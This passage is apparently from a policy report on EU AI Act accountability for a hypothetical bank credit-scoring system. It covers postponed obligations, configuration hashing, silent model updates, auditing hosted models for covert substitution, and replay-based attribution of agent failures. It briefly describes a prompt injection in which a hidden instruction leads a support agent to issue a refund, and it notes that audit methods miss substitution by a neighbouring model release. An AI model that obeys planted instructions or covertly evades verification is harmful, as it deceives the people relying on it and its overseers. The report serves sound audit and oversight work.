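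This gives the vendor a reason to sell early and to describe later changes as minor. It is unclear, for instance, whether retraining the scoring model every few months would count as a significant change in design. To decide, an authority would have to compare the current design with the one on sale in 2027, which the Act would not have required the vendor to document.

### Does any duty already apply to the bank's system?

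Mahale argues that the postponement left two provisions in force without the records they depend on. Article 73 requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents, and Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the deployer for an explanation. Both are in Chapter IX of the Act, and the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III. On this reading, both have applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep logs for a listed use.

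The wording of the new calendar gives Mahale some support. The original Article 113 delayed the classification rule for regulated products together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever they appeared. The European Union's amendment drops that phrase and lists only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, leaving out Articles 73 and 86.

However, Articles 73 and 86 both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk. The amendment postponed all of Article 6 except paragraph 5, which deals with guidelines from the Commission. Until December 2027, therefore, no applicable rule classifies credit scoring as high-risk, and duties about high-risk systems would seem to apply to nothing. Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone, gives Mahale's reading only weak support. Article 86 refers to the uses listed there, which helps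 identify the systems it means, but it covers only those that are high-risk, and Article 6 contains exceptions under which a listed system is not high-risk. The support is weaker still for Article 73, which depends on the high-risk label alone.

The exemption for existing systems is a bigger problem for Mahale. It exempts "operators", a term that includes both providers and deployers, from the whole Act except the rules on prohibited practices. Any credit-scoring system in use today was on the market before December 2027, so the vendor and the bank would be exempt from Articles 73 and 86 until the system is significantly redesigned after that date. The cutoff date is uncertain because the exemption refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and different sections of that chapter start on different dates. Recital 39 refers to the time before "the relevant provisions" apply, which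 suggests the postponed date.

Mahale is right that the dates for Chapter IX did not change, but the two Articles probably cannot yet be used against the vendor or the bank. If so, an applicant whom the bank refuses today is worse off than Mahale suggests, because the applicant has no right to an explanation under the Act, in addition to having no legally required log.

### The language model and the Commission's powers

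The language model that summarises payslips in the bank's system may already be subject to a documentation duty. It is probably a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The duties in Article 53 have applied to such models since 2 August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them. Developers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

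The developer must keep an up-to-date file on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and supply it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give companies such as the vendor enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The first two duties do not apply if the developer released the model under a free and open-source licence and made its parameters public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If the vendor chose an open-source model, the file may therefore not exist.

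Article 53 does not require a log of individual uses. The developer's file might include a useful warning for an investigator that the model tends to omit details from long documents, but it could not show whether the model left out a particular applicant's second income.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the AI Office can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures from their developers, and impose sanctions. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

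The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The bank's vendor bought its language model from another company, so the national authority still supervises the vendor's system. If the model's developer sold its own credit-scoring product, the AI Office would normally supervise the developer, while the national authority would still supervise the bank.

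For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and seal them during an inspection. The amendment also lets it order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which goes beyond the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority. Such an order could stop the company from deleting logs after six months, but it can't recover logs already deleted or steps the system never recorded.

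## Is the system in use the one that was assessed?

The vendor's test report and the conformity assessment are evidence about the bank's refusals only if the bank runs the system that the vendor tested. If the vendor measured the error rate in January and the bank was running something different by June, an investigator can learn nothing from the report about the applicant who scored 540, even if the report is accurate.

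Deciding whether two systems are the same requires a list of what to compare. Azarang names the factors that together determine how such a system behaves: source code, model version, instructions, tool definitions, retrieval settings, runtime settings and the environment it runs in. These factors make up the system's behavioural configuration, and each can change while the others stay the same.

### One label, many configurations

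Suppose the vendor sells the whole product as "version 3", whatever the versions of the models inside it. Any of these changes could leave that label in place:

| Part of the configuration | In the bank's system | A change under the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that passes data between the steps | A fix that rounds monthly income down |
| Models | The language model and the scoring model | A new language model behind the old name |
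| Instructions | The text that tells the language model how to summarise | One reworded sentence |
| Tools | The account lookup | Three months of transactions instead of twelve |
| Retrieval sources | The bank's databases | A copy that is updated once a month |
| Runtime settings | The cut-off and the maximum length of a summary | A shorter maximum |

An engineer who wants shorter summaries might change a sentence in the language model's instructions from "List every source of income in the documents" to "State the applicant's main source of income". The model would then leave out second incomes, and applicants who have one would get lower scores. The hashes of the code and both models would still match, but the vendor ran its tests with the old wording, so the results would no longer show how the system treats these applicants.

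A hash of the whole configuration would reveal the change. The vendor hashes each part, lists the results in a fixed order, and hashes the list. The final value can be recorded in the test report and the log, and comparing the lists shows which part differs. Names are less reliable because a model can change without its name changing. Azarang cites a study of the largest public registry of AI models, in which about 41% of changes to models' weights (the numbers they learn in training) appeared in neither the name nor the documentation.

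A hash of the whole configuration would never match between a test machine and the bank's server, because the two have different addresses and passwords. Azarang's solution is to declare in advance which parts must be identical and which may differ. If the vendor lets each bank set its own cut-off, the cut-off belongs among the parts that may differ, even though it determines who gets a loan.

Matching hashes also don't guarantee matching outputs. The hash can cover which database the system queries, but not the data it retrieves, such as an account balance, and the language model's wording can still vary between runs. The vendor can hash only the files it has, so if the system uses another company's language model over the internet, the vendor can list only the model name that company's service reports.

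For simpler systems, the records that software engineers already keep are enough. According to Azarang, this is true when the models are pinned to exact versions, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools never change, and the system retrieves nothing while it runs. A hash of the source code then identifies the whole configuration, and Azarang expects no benefit from anything more elaborate. A scoring program with a fixed points table would meet these conditions, but the bank's system would not because it fetches account data for every application.

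### What do development platforms record?

Most vendors will rely on whatever their development platform records by default. In August 2026 Azarang published a survey of the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 that build and release software and 27 that serve models or run AI agents. None recorded a hash-based identity of the full configuration by default, though two offered a partial one as an option. Sixteen of the 27 model-serving and agent platforms gave the configuration, or most of it, a fixed version number by default.

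A fixed version number is better than a label that anyone can reuse, but the reader has to trust the platform to keep it fixed. Some version numbers also cover less of the system than they seem to. On Google's Vertex AI, a numbered revision of an agent stores the addresses of files instead of their contents. On Vercel, a team's routing rules can change which model answers a request without creating a new version.

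The survey is limited because it graded platforms' documentation rather than their behavior, and because a vendor can always compute its own hash. Azarang used an AI model, Claude, for both rounds of grading. The second round was blind to the first, but agreement between two runs of the same tool is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. On the question about full configurations, the rounds agreed for 43 of the 47 platforms. For the other four, only the first round credited the platform with a default hash, and Azarang adopted the stricter grade.

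A second study in the same paper asked whether software projects deliver the checks they promise. Azarang examined 30 public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Fifteen of them had adopted attestation tools, which publish a signed statement linking the hash of a released file to the process that built it. The results for those fifteen were:

- In five, an outsider could check the link from end to end.
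- Two fell short, because they published files with hashes but no attestation that anyone could find.
- Eight were undetermined. Seven of these had released only source code on GitHub, so there was no built file to check.

Five out of seven is a respectable result for the projects that Azarang could measure, but the sample is very small. The seven source-only projects may well have valid attestations in the package registries where they publish their built files, which the study did not examine. Azarang added the rule for such cases after finishing the grading, and it moved nine of the 30 repositories from a measured result to "undetermined". The study did not cover instructions or retrieval. It tested the link between a file and its build, which is easier to check, yet outsiders often could not check that link in the place where the project had said they could.

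### What do model providers disclose?

The vendor's hardest problem is the part of the configuration that another company runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scores nine companies that offer their own models and seven services that host other companies' models. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and has no public disclosure tying it to a named version and a date. It scores the nine model companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary customer access. Those companies averaged 44% of the available points, from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere.

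The scores are low because published safety results are rarely tied to a model version that customers can request. Seven of the nine companies publish quantitative safety results, and all nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, however, discusses "gpt-5-main" without identifying which dated snapshot it describes. Only Anthropic named the evaluated model by a fixed identifier that customers can use, and some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one evaluated.

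A model's name can also stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. If the bank's vendor had built its system on "deepseek-chat", the system's configuration hash would have stayed the same throughout.

Hosting services can introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. Hosts may also run a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Only one of the seven, Together AI, disclosed quantisation for each model. Replicate identifies every deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available, so fixed identifiers are evidently practical for at least one commercial host.

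One person did the scoring, and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure only public disclosure. A company may tell a paying customer more, and a national authority can request the developer's documentation under Article 53. The authority would still have to match that documentation to the model that summarised the applicant's payslips.

### When does a change make it a new system?

The AI Act allows a system's configuration to change after assessment, as long as the change is not a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. If the bank makes such a change,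 it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

For systems that keep learning after release, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. For example, the vendor might write that the scoring model will adjust to new repayment data and that its accuracy will stay within stated limits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether drift counts as "foreseen" if the provider set its limits but could not predict its course.

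CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines several doubtful cases. In one, an employer uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust a hiring system's scoring weights and lower its cut-off. In another, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version. In both cases, whether the system is still the one that was assessed depends largely on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the assessment's scope. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

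The bank raised its cut-off from 520 to 600, which resembles the hiring case. If the vendor assessed the system for cut-offs between 500 and 650, the bank has probably used the product as intended. If the vendor assessed it only at 520, an authority could ask whether the change affected accuracy or the treatment of different groups.

The reworded instruction is harder to classify. CERRE lists revised instructions that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might change a model's instructions instead of retraining it, then argue that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect is the same. That argument ought to fail under the wording of Article 3(23), because the definition depends on how the change affects compliance or purpose and doesn't mention the technique. But someone still has to show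 the effect by testing both versions, which requires a copy of the old instructions.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes a much simpler rule, under which any change to the hash of the configuration is a substantial modification. An authority could apply this rule in seconds, but it would require a new conformity assessment whenever an engineer corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, which the Act's definition of substantial modification does not support. The hash is more useful as a trigger for review, where the vendor decides whether each change was substantial and records the reasons.

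Abraham and Bucknall's proposal is more graduated. They would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results shift beyond a threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold | Updated documentation |
| Component | Someone changes the instructions, filters, retrieval, routing or tools | Disclosure within a fixed period |

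They designed these for general-purpose models, but a similar component trigger would catch the vendor's reworded sentence even if nobody had noticed its effect. The thresholds are only illustrative so far. They also concede that companies could tune their models to the fixed prompts and let behaviour drift elsewhere.

An update to one system can also make another system perform worse, even if nobody modified the second. CERRE describes a hospital where one product estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to set its alarms. An update to the first improves its accuracy and stays within the vendor's declared plan. The alarms may still get worse, because they now receive scores unlike those they were tested on. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen at the bank if its scoring model and language model were separate products from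 separate vendors.

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) points out that the Act also lacks a test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. Its existing mechanism only covers whether one system remains the same over time. Suppose the vendor sells its product to ten banks, each with its own settings, and a supervisor discovers that one bank's system ignores second incomes. It is unclear whether that finding applies to the other nine.

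Ferrario would treat two systems as the same if they have the same intended purpose, the same "trustworthiness profile" and the same measured level of trustworthiness at that moment. The profile is the set of requirements that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, robustness and fairness, and how each is measured. This test is less strict than comparing hashes, which would almost never match between two banks. But it combines the properties into one level, so Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one if the others remained high. The Act's requirements apply separately, and a vendor cannot make up for poor data governance with better accuracy. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has yet tried it in an audit. For the ten banks, the supervisor might get further with the vendor's lists of configuration parts, which would show which banks use the faulty sentence.

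### Can an outsider check which model is running?

All of these comparisons assume that the recorded configuration is the one that ran. An outsider could test that assumption in three ways, which differ in how much they prove and how much help they require from the company being examined.

The simplest way to check is with a signed hash. The vendor signs the hash of the assessed configuration with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed that value. A supervisor who obtains the bank's files can hash them and compare the result with the signed hash. For a hosted model, the supervisor has no files to hash and sees only a value that the host reports. Abraham and Bucknall consider Replicate's hashes the strongest identifiers in their sample and write that an evaluator can use them to confirm that the model is identical bit for bit, but this is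 true only if Replicate runs the models its identifiers refer to.

Some processors close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter. The chip hashes the software and model loaded there and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. A customer can check what is running by comparing the signed hash with a published value. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running a small Llama model. The protected version processed about 15% less text per second with a single request and about 3% less with 64 simultaneous requests. The slowdown might differ for a large model spread over many chips.

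The host has to adopt the technology and offer the signed results to customers, somebody has to publish trustworthy hashes of the model and the software around it, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. These requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than cost. The signed results cover only what was loaded into the protected area, so any instructions that the vendor's own server sends with each request need a separate check.

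Statistical comparison requires no help from the host. The tester sends prompts and judges whether the claimed model would plausibly have written the answers. Cai and colleagues found that the simpler versions work badly. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can usually make it claim another identity. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy, but these were right only 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another test compared the distribution of answers, but it no longer reliably detected the substitution when the host sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are a much stronger signal, but four of the eleven services they listed did not return them.

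Checking is also difficult because honest hosts choose their own settings for random variation, discourage repetition to different degrees and add default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these differences from fraud. It measures how surprising each answer in a batch would be if the claimed model had written it. Because a host's settings influence every answer, it then adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch and counts the answers that still look out of place. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the batch.

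With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The charges for each audit were less than 16 US cents. An earlier paper, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), reported good results against quantised copies. TokenRhythm's adapted version of that test caught none of the 10% substitutions when it also had to allow for the range of honest settings.

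The exceptions matter more for compliance than the average. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. *API-TAIL* never detected the older release when it answered one request in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered one in four. An investigator would want to find this kind of switch between neighbouring releases after an unannounced update. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it when a company keeps its model private.

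*API-TAIL* would also not help much with the reworded sentence, because it treats default instructions as part of a host's legitimate variation and is calibrated to tolerate them. It might reveal that a cheaper model is writing the bank's summaries. But to find out that the instructions no longer require every source of income, a supervisor would have to obtain the instructions or test the system with applicants who have two sources.

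## Can a log show which step caused an outcome?

Even if the supervisor has established that the bank ran the version the vendor tested, the applicant who scored 540 still wants to know what went wrong. The refusal came at the end of a trajectory, which is the ordered sequence of model calls, retrievals and tool uses that led to one outcome. The system looked up the account, the language model summarised the documents, the scoring model returned 540, a rule compared that score with the cut-off of 600, and the software sent the refusal letter.

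A good log records the order of these steps, their inputs and outputs, and when each happened. That is enough to find mistakes. Suppose the lookup returned a balance that was a month out of date, and the summary left out a second income. Both mistakes came before the refusal, but the log doesn't show whether either caused it. The score might have been 545 with the right balance and 620 with the second income, or the bank might have refused the applicant anyway.

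Blaming the last step before the harm works no better. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, makes the payment and then sends the customer a polite reply. The payment step only carried out a decision the agent had already made, even though its log entry looks like the cause.

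Saying that a step caused an outcome means that the outcome would have been different, or less likely, without that step. An ordinary log records only what happened.

### How replay works

Replay means re-running a recorded trajectory, unchanged or with one step altered, to see what follows. Suppose the investigator suspects the reworded instruction, which told the language model to state the applicant's main source of income instead of every source. The test would go like this:

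1. Restore everything the language model had that afternoon: the documents, the instructions and the settings, along with the account data the scoring model used.
2. Run the rest of the trajectory 100 times without changing anything, and count the refusals.
3. Restore the same state, put back the old wording, and run it another 100 times.
4. Compare the two counts.

If the system refuses the applicant in 95 of the unchanged runs and in 15 of the runs with the old wording, the new wording raised the chance of refusal by 80 percentage points. The unchanged runs are needed because the model might sometimes mention the second income under the new wording too. Without them, an investigator would also credit the old wording with refusals that disappeared by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls such runs a paired placebo.

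Shah lists five kinds of change an investigator can make at a step: draw the action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the text the model was working from, or use a different model from that step on.

The investigator can check whether the missing income affected the score by adding it to the stored summary by hand and passing the result to the scoring model. If that model always gives the same score for the same inputs, one run is enough.

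### Why a replay may not match the original

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on a list of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text.

In practice, a log often doesn't show which step caused an outcome, because rerunning the same request can produce a different answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large open model gave 80 different answers when the company sent it the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New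 York City".

The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers together. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but one of them can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the text after that point may then differ. The bank's summary could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the same server at 14:07, which neither the bank nor the vendor would have on record.

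Thinking Machines Lab also rewrote the underlying calculations to add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar approach that also lets users fix the random choices at temperatures above zero. A replay still has to use the same equipment, because the number and version of the chips can also change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

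Data and tools outside the model also complicate the replay. The account will have changed since the refusal, so the replay has to use a stored copy of the data. Tools that act on the world are harder to handle, because replaying the last step of the bank's trajectory would send the applicant a second refusal letter. Shah leaves such tools out and uses harmless stand-ins. That is reasonable for the letter, which comes last, but a stand-in for a tool in the middle of a trajectory has to return what the real tool would have returned in the altered trajectory, which may be unknown.

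Even a careful snapshot can omit information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored each one several times. The environment's tools failed at random, and a fixed program replaced the language model. Restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at nine points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had matching hashes but did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

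An investigator can detect a faulty replay by replaying the trajectory unchanged and comparing it, step by step, with the original log. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault here, and so would comparing final results, because the final grade was the same in every case.

How often a recorded run can be rebuilt depends on the system. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, re-ran the recorded commands of coding agents in sealed environments with no network access and rebuilt 70 of 94 trajectories. Most live business systems are less controlled than these environments, so their runs may be harder to rebuild.

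### A worked example of four steps

Replay also requires choosing how to handle the steps after the one being tested. Mahale uses a small invented system to show that this choice can determine which step is blamed.

The system has four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. The first is idle and affects nothing. The second is a retrieval. The third is idle again. The fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. Chance alone sets the first three, with equal odds. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call:

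y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the run to be explained, the four values were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. To measure a step's effect, Mahale draws that step again as the system would have drawn it, works out the average outcome, and subtracts the actual outcome of 1. There are three ways to treat the later steps:

- Draw them all afresh. Mahale calls the result the marginal total effect.
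- Let them react to the change, but reuse the random numbers from the original run. This is the total effect under common random numbers.
- Hold them at the values they had in the original run. This gives the direct effect.

| Step | Later steps drawn afresh | Original random numbers reused | Later values held |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
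| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When Mahale redraws the later steps, the first idle step gets the same score as the retrieval, although it has no influence. Redrawing the retrieval gives it an average value of 0.5, so the tool call and the outcome also average 0.5, which is 0.5 below the original outcome. Redrawing the idle step also redraws the retrieval, which comes later, so the score is the same. This is true of every possible run of the system, and more replays would not distinguish the two steps.

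Reusing the original random numbers distinguishes the idle step from the retrieval. If only the idle step changes, the retrieval and everything else come out as 1 again, so the effect is exactly 0. If the retrieval changes, the tool call copies the new value, and the outcome again falls to 0.5 on average.

The direct effect of the retrieval is half as large because the tool call stays at 1 whatever the retrieval returns. The other −0.25, which Mahale calls the mediated effect, reached the outcome through the tool call. This split is less reliable than it looks because it depends on cases in which the retrieval returns 0 and the tool call still returns 1, which the real system would produce only one time in ten.

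### When a decisive step scores zero

Reusing the random numbers can also miss a step's direct effect. On about one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value to the retrieval. If the retrieval is 1, the tool call is 0 and the outcome is 0.5. If the retrieval is changed to 0, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is therefore zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25. Resampling the later steps also gives zero on these runs.

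The two influences cancel exactly only because they have equal weight. No exact zeros appeared when Mahale tried other weights, so the example is a deliberate worst case. It still shows that an investigator can't assume a step did nothing just because it had no measured effect.

The measured effect can also be zero because a step is deterministic. If the bank's scoring model always returns 540 for these inputs, drawing its output again changes nothing, and the measured effect is zero however much the score mattered. The investigator has to change the inputs or force a different score instead. Mahale suggests reporting how often each redraw changed the action, so that readers can recognise such cases.

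Percentages of blame also need care, because a step's direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. For example, a retrieval might support approval directly while also prompting a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's variants, a step had a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through a later step, for a total of +0.30. The indirect effect is therefore 133% of the total, which can't be interpreted as a share.

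### Two defensible answers to "which step?"

Shah also resamples the later steps and recognizes that this can make early, irrelevant steps appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. Shah calls this the point of commitment, the last step where a different decision could still have prevented the run from failing.

Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step system and compared it with choosing the largest effect under the original random numbers. Shah's rule picked the tool call in every run, while the alternative disagreed in 52 of them, picking the retrieval each time. Mahale does not count this against Shah, because one rule finds where the outcome became settled and the other finds which step's own action made the difference.

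A manager at the bank who is deciding where to put a last human check wants to know at which step the refusal became settled, while the vendor's engineers want to know which component to repair. Someone who tells an authority that "the retrieval caused the refusal" therefore has to say whether they mean that the refusal became settled at that step or that the retrieval component needs repair.

Sometimes an outcome depends on more than one step. Suppose the correct balance alone would have lifted the applicant above 600, and so would the second income alone. The refusal then required both mistakes. When tested separately, each mistake appears fully responsible, so the blame adds up to 200%. Shah handles this with the Shapley value, a game theory method that averages each step's contribution over every combination of the others. In an artificial system with two such faults, the method gave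 them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of steps, so Shah estimates the value from a sample for long trajectories.

### What a log would have to contain

Mahale derives twelve requirements for records from these calculations and groups them into levels:

| Level | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|
| L0 | Assess the system as a whole, from the documentation and logs the AI Act requires |
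| L1 | Put the steps behind one decision in order, with their inputs and outputs |
| L2 | Re-run one step with a change while keeping the original randomness |
| L3 | Defend the result against a challenge, including its uncertainty |

Mahale thinks that most commercial logging tools already reach L1, and that no provision of the Act asks for L2. Four of the requirements for L2 matter most:

- Recorded randomness. Each random choice should come from a key made up only of the trajectory's identifier, the step and the number of the repetition. If the random numbers depend on the order in which the program happens to ask for them, a changed run uses different ones, and an idle step can again look decisive. This costs nothing if engineers design it in, but they cannot add it afterwards.
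- Sampling distributions. The log should keep the probabilities from which the model chose each token, or a sufficient summary of them.
- A fingerprint of the serving system. This covers the model version and any quantisation, the software versions, the type of chip, and whether the results depend on batch size.
- Captured external state. The log should hold whatever each tool read, and when.

The sampling distributions take the most storage, but they are needed to keep a rerun as close as possible to the original after an early step is changed. The change gives the model slightly different text to work from, which shifts its probabilities, and even a small shift can make the same random number select a different token. If the two runs' probabilities overlap by 82%, the best possible method makes them choose the same token 82% of the time, but it needs both lists of probabilities. Reusing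 the random number alone gave 63% agreement in Mahale's most favourable case and 0.4% in the least favourable, which had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. These figures come from artificial probabilities, not from a language model.

Under Mahale's requirements, each tool should also be marked as having irreversible effects or not. A replay must block any tool that has them, and the record must show that the tool was blocked.

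The vendor could do all this for its own scoring model, but probably not for a language model that another company hosts. Only the host knows which chip and software served the request, and Cai and colleagues found that some hosts do not return token probabilities. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that exact replay may be impossible with hosted models. They instead check that unchanged replays behave like the original to within a margin set in advance, then run each version many times and compare how often the outcome occurs.

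This suggests that Mahale is too strict in treating L2 as the lowest level at which questions of cause can be answered. The investigator can answer one such question, whether the missing income led to the refusal, with the stored summary, the account data and a copy of the scoring model. Finding out whether the reworded instruction made omissions more common takes repeated runs, but not the original random numbers. The investigator needs the full set of L2 records for the narrower question of what would have happened that afternoon, with the same random numbers, if one step had gone differently.

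The specification is based entirely on constructed examples, and no provider has tried to meet it. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the features that logging tools display, such as how long a step took, how much text it produced and whether it was the final action, can be used to identify the steps that affected the outcome. The experiment needed a live, regulated system, but none was available, so Mahale published the plan without running it. Nobody knows, therefore, how often a decisive step would score zero in a real credit decision.

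### How well can people and models find the step in real logs?

Without replay, someone has to read the log and judge which step caused the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, three experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them about 84 hours in all, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers. The best automated method, using language models of the time, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

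Part of the difficulty lay in the logs, which contained what the agents wrote but not what they had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures could not be reliably attributed from such logs. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and then removed parts of them:

| What the automated investigator had | Right component | Right step |
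|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete records, including inputs and configuration | 66% | 30% |
| Complete records and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

Fuller records helped far more than replay did, so a vendor with a limited budget has reason to log the full input to every step first.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder in longer trajectories. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), failed trajectories averaged 156 steps, and the mistake typically came 48 steps before the end. The best method, which used a small model, found the right step in 24.1% of 1,140 cases. When two of the people who supplied the answers independently marked the same failure, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of the pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

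Given those figures, the expert answers may be wrong. Shen and colleagues tested this by replaying 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They restarted the agent from many points along each run, about 330 times per run, and measured how its chance of success changed from step to step. Then they asked four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to read each run and name the first mistake. Only seven of the 188 answers named the step at which the chance of success fell most. At 66% of the steps the models named, the measured chance did not fall at all. GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A human annotator made only one false report of this kind, but the measured chance did not fall at five of the ten steps that this person named and Shen and colleagues tested.

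This result should be treated with caution because Shen and colleagues firmly established both ends of the largest fall in only 13 of the 47 runs, and with 16 restarts on either side of a step, they could easily miss a small fall. Still, restarting the agent at the point identified from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a model had picked did not help.

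Researchers can avoid relying on judgement by inserting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failures, each produced by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The cause is certain, but such cases provide little evidence about failures with several causes or no identifiable cause. In the customer-service tasks examined in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), most failures contained no decisive action because the agent had failed to do something, and a log has no entry for a step the agent never took.

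Canale and Soulis tested whether a model could find a repair. In a simulated back office, they gave 13 models the complete records of 62 failed runs and let each model replace one action per run. They restored the run at that point and let the original agent continue. The best model's repairs raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though its lead over the other models was too small to be reliable. The simulation always restores a run exactly, but the bank's system would not. A repair also may not reveal the original cause. Adding a second lookup of the applicant's income just before the scoring step might fix the result without showing why the summary had left the income out.

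### Where the trail leaves the system

All these studies gave the investigator the whole trajectory. Outsiders usually have less. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that the social network X has published for the system that chooses which posts its users see. It runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards from each decision to whatever produced it, until they found the source or the trail left the published code. They sorted what they found into four classes, which would apply to the bank's system roughly as follows:

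| Class | What the auditor can see | In the bank's system |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its values | A cut-off rule with 600 written into the code |
| II | The logic only | The same rule, with the cut-off set elsewhere |
| III | Only that the system calls something | A language model hosted by another company |
| IV | Only a name | A customer list that the code mentions but does not contain |

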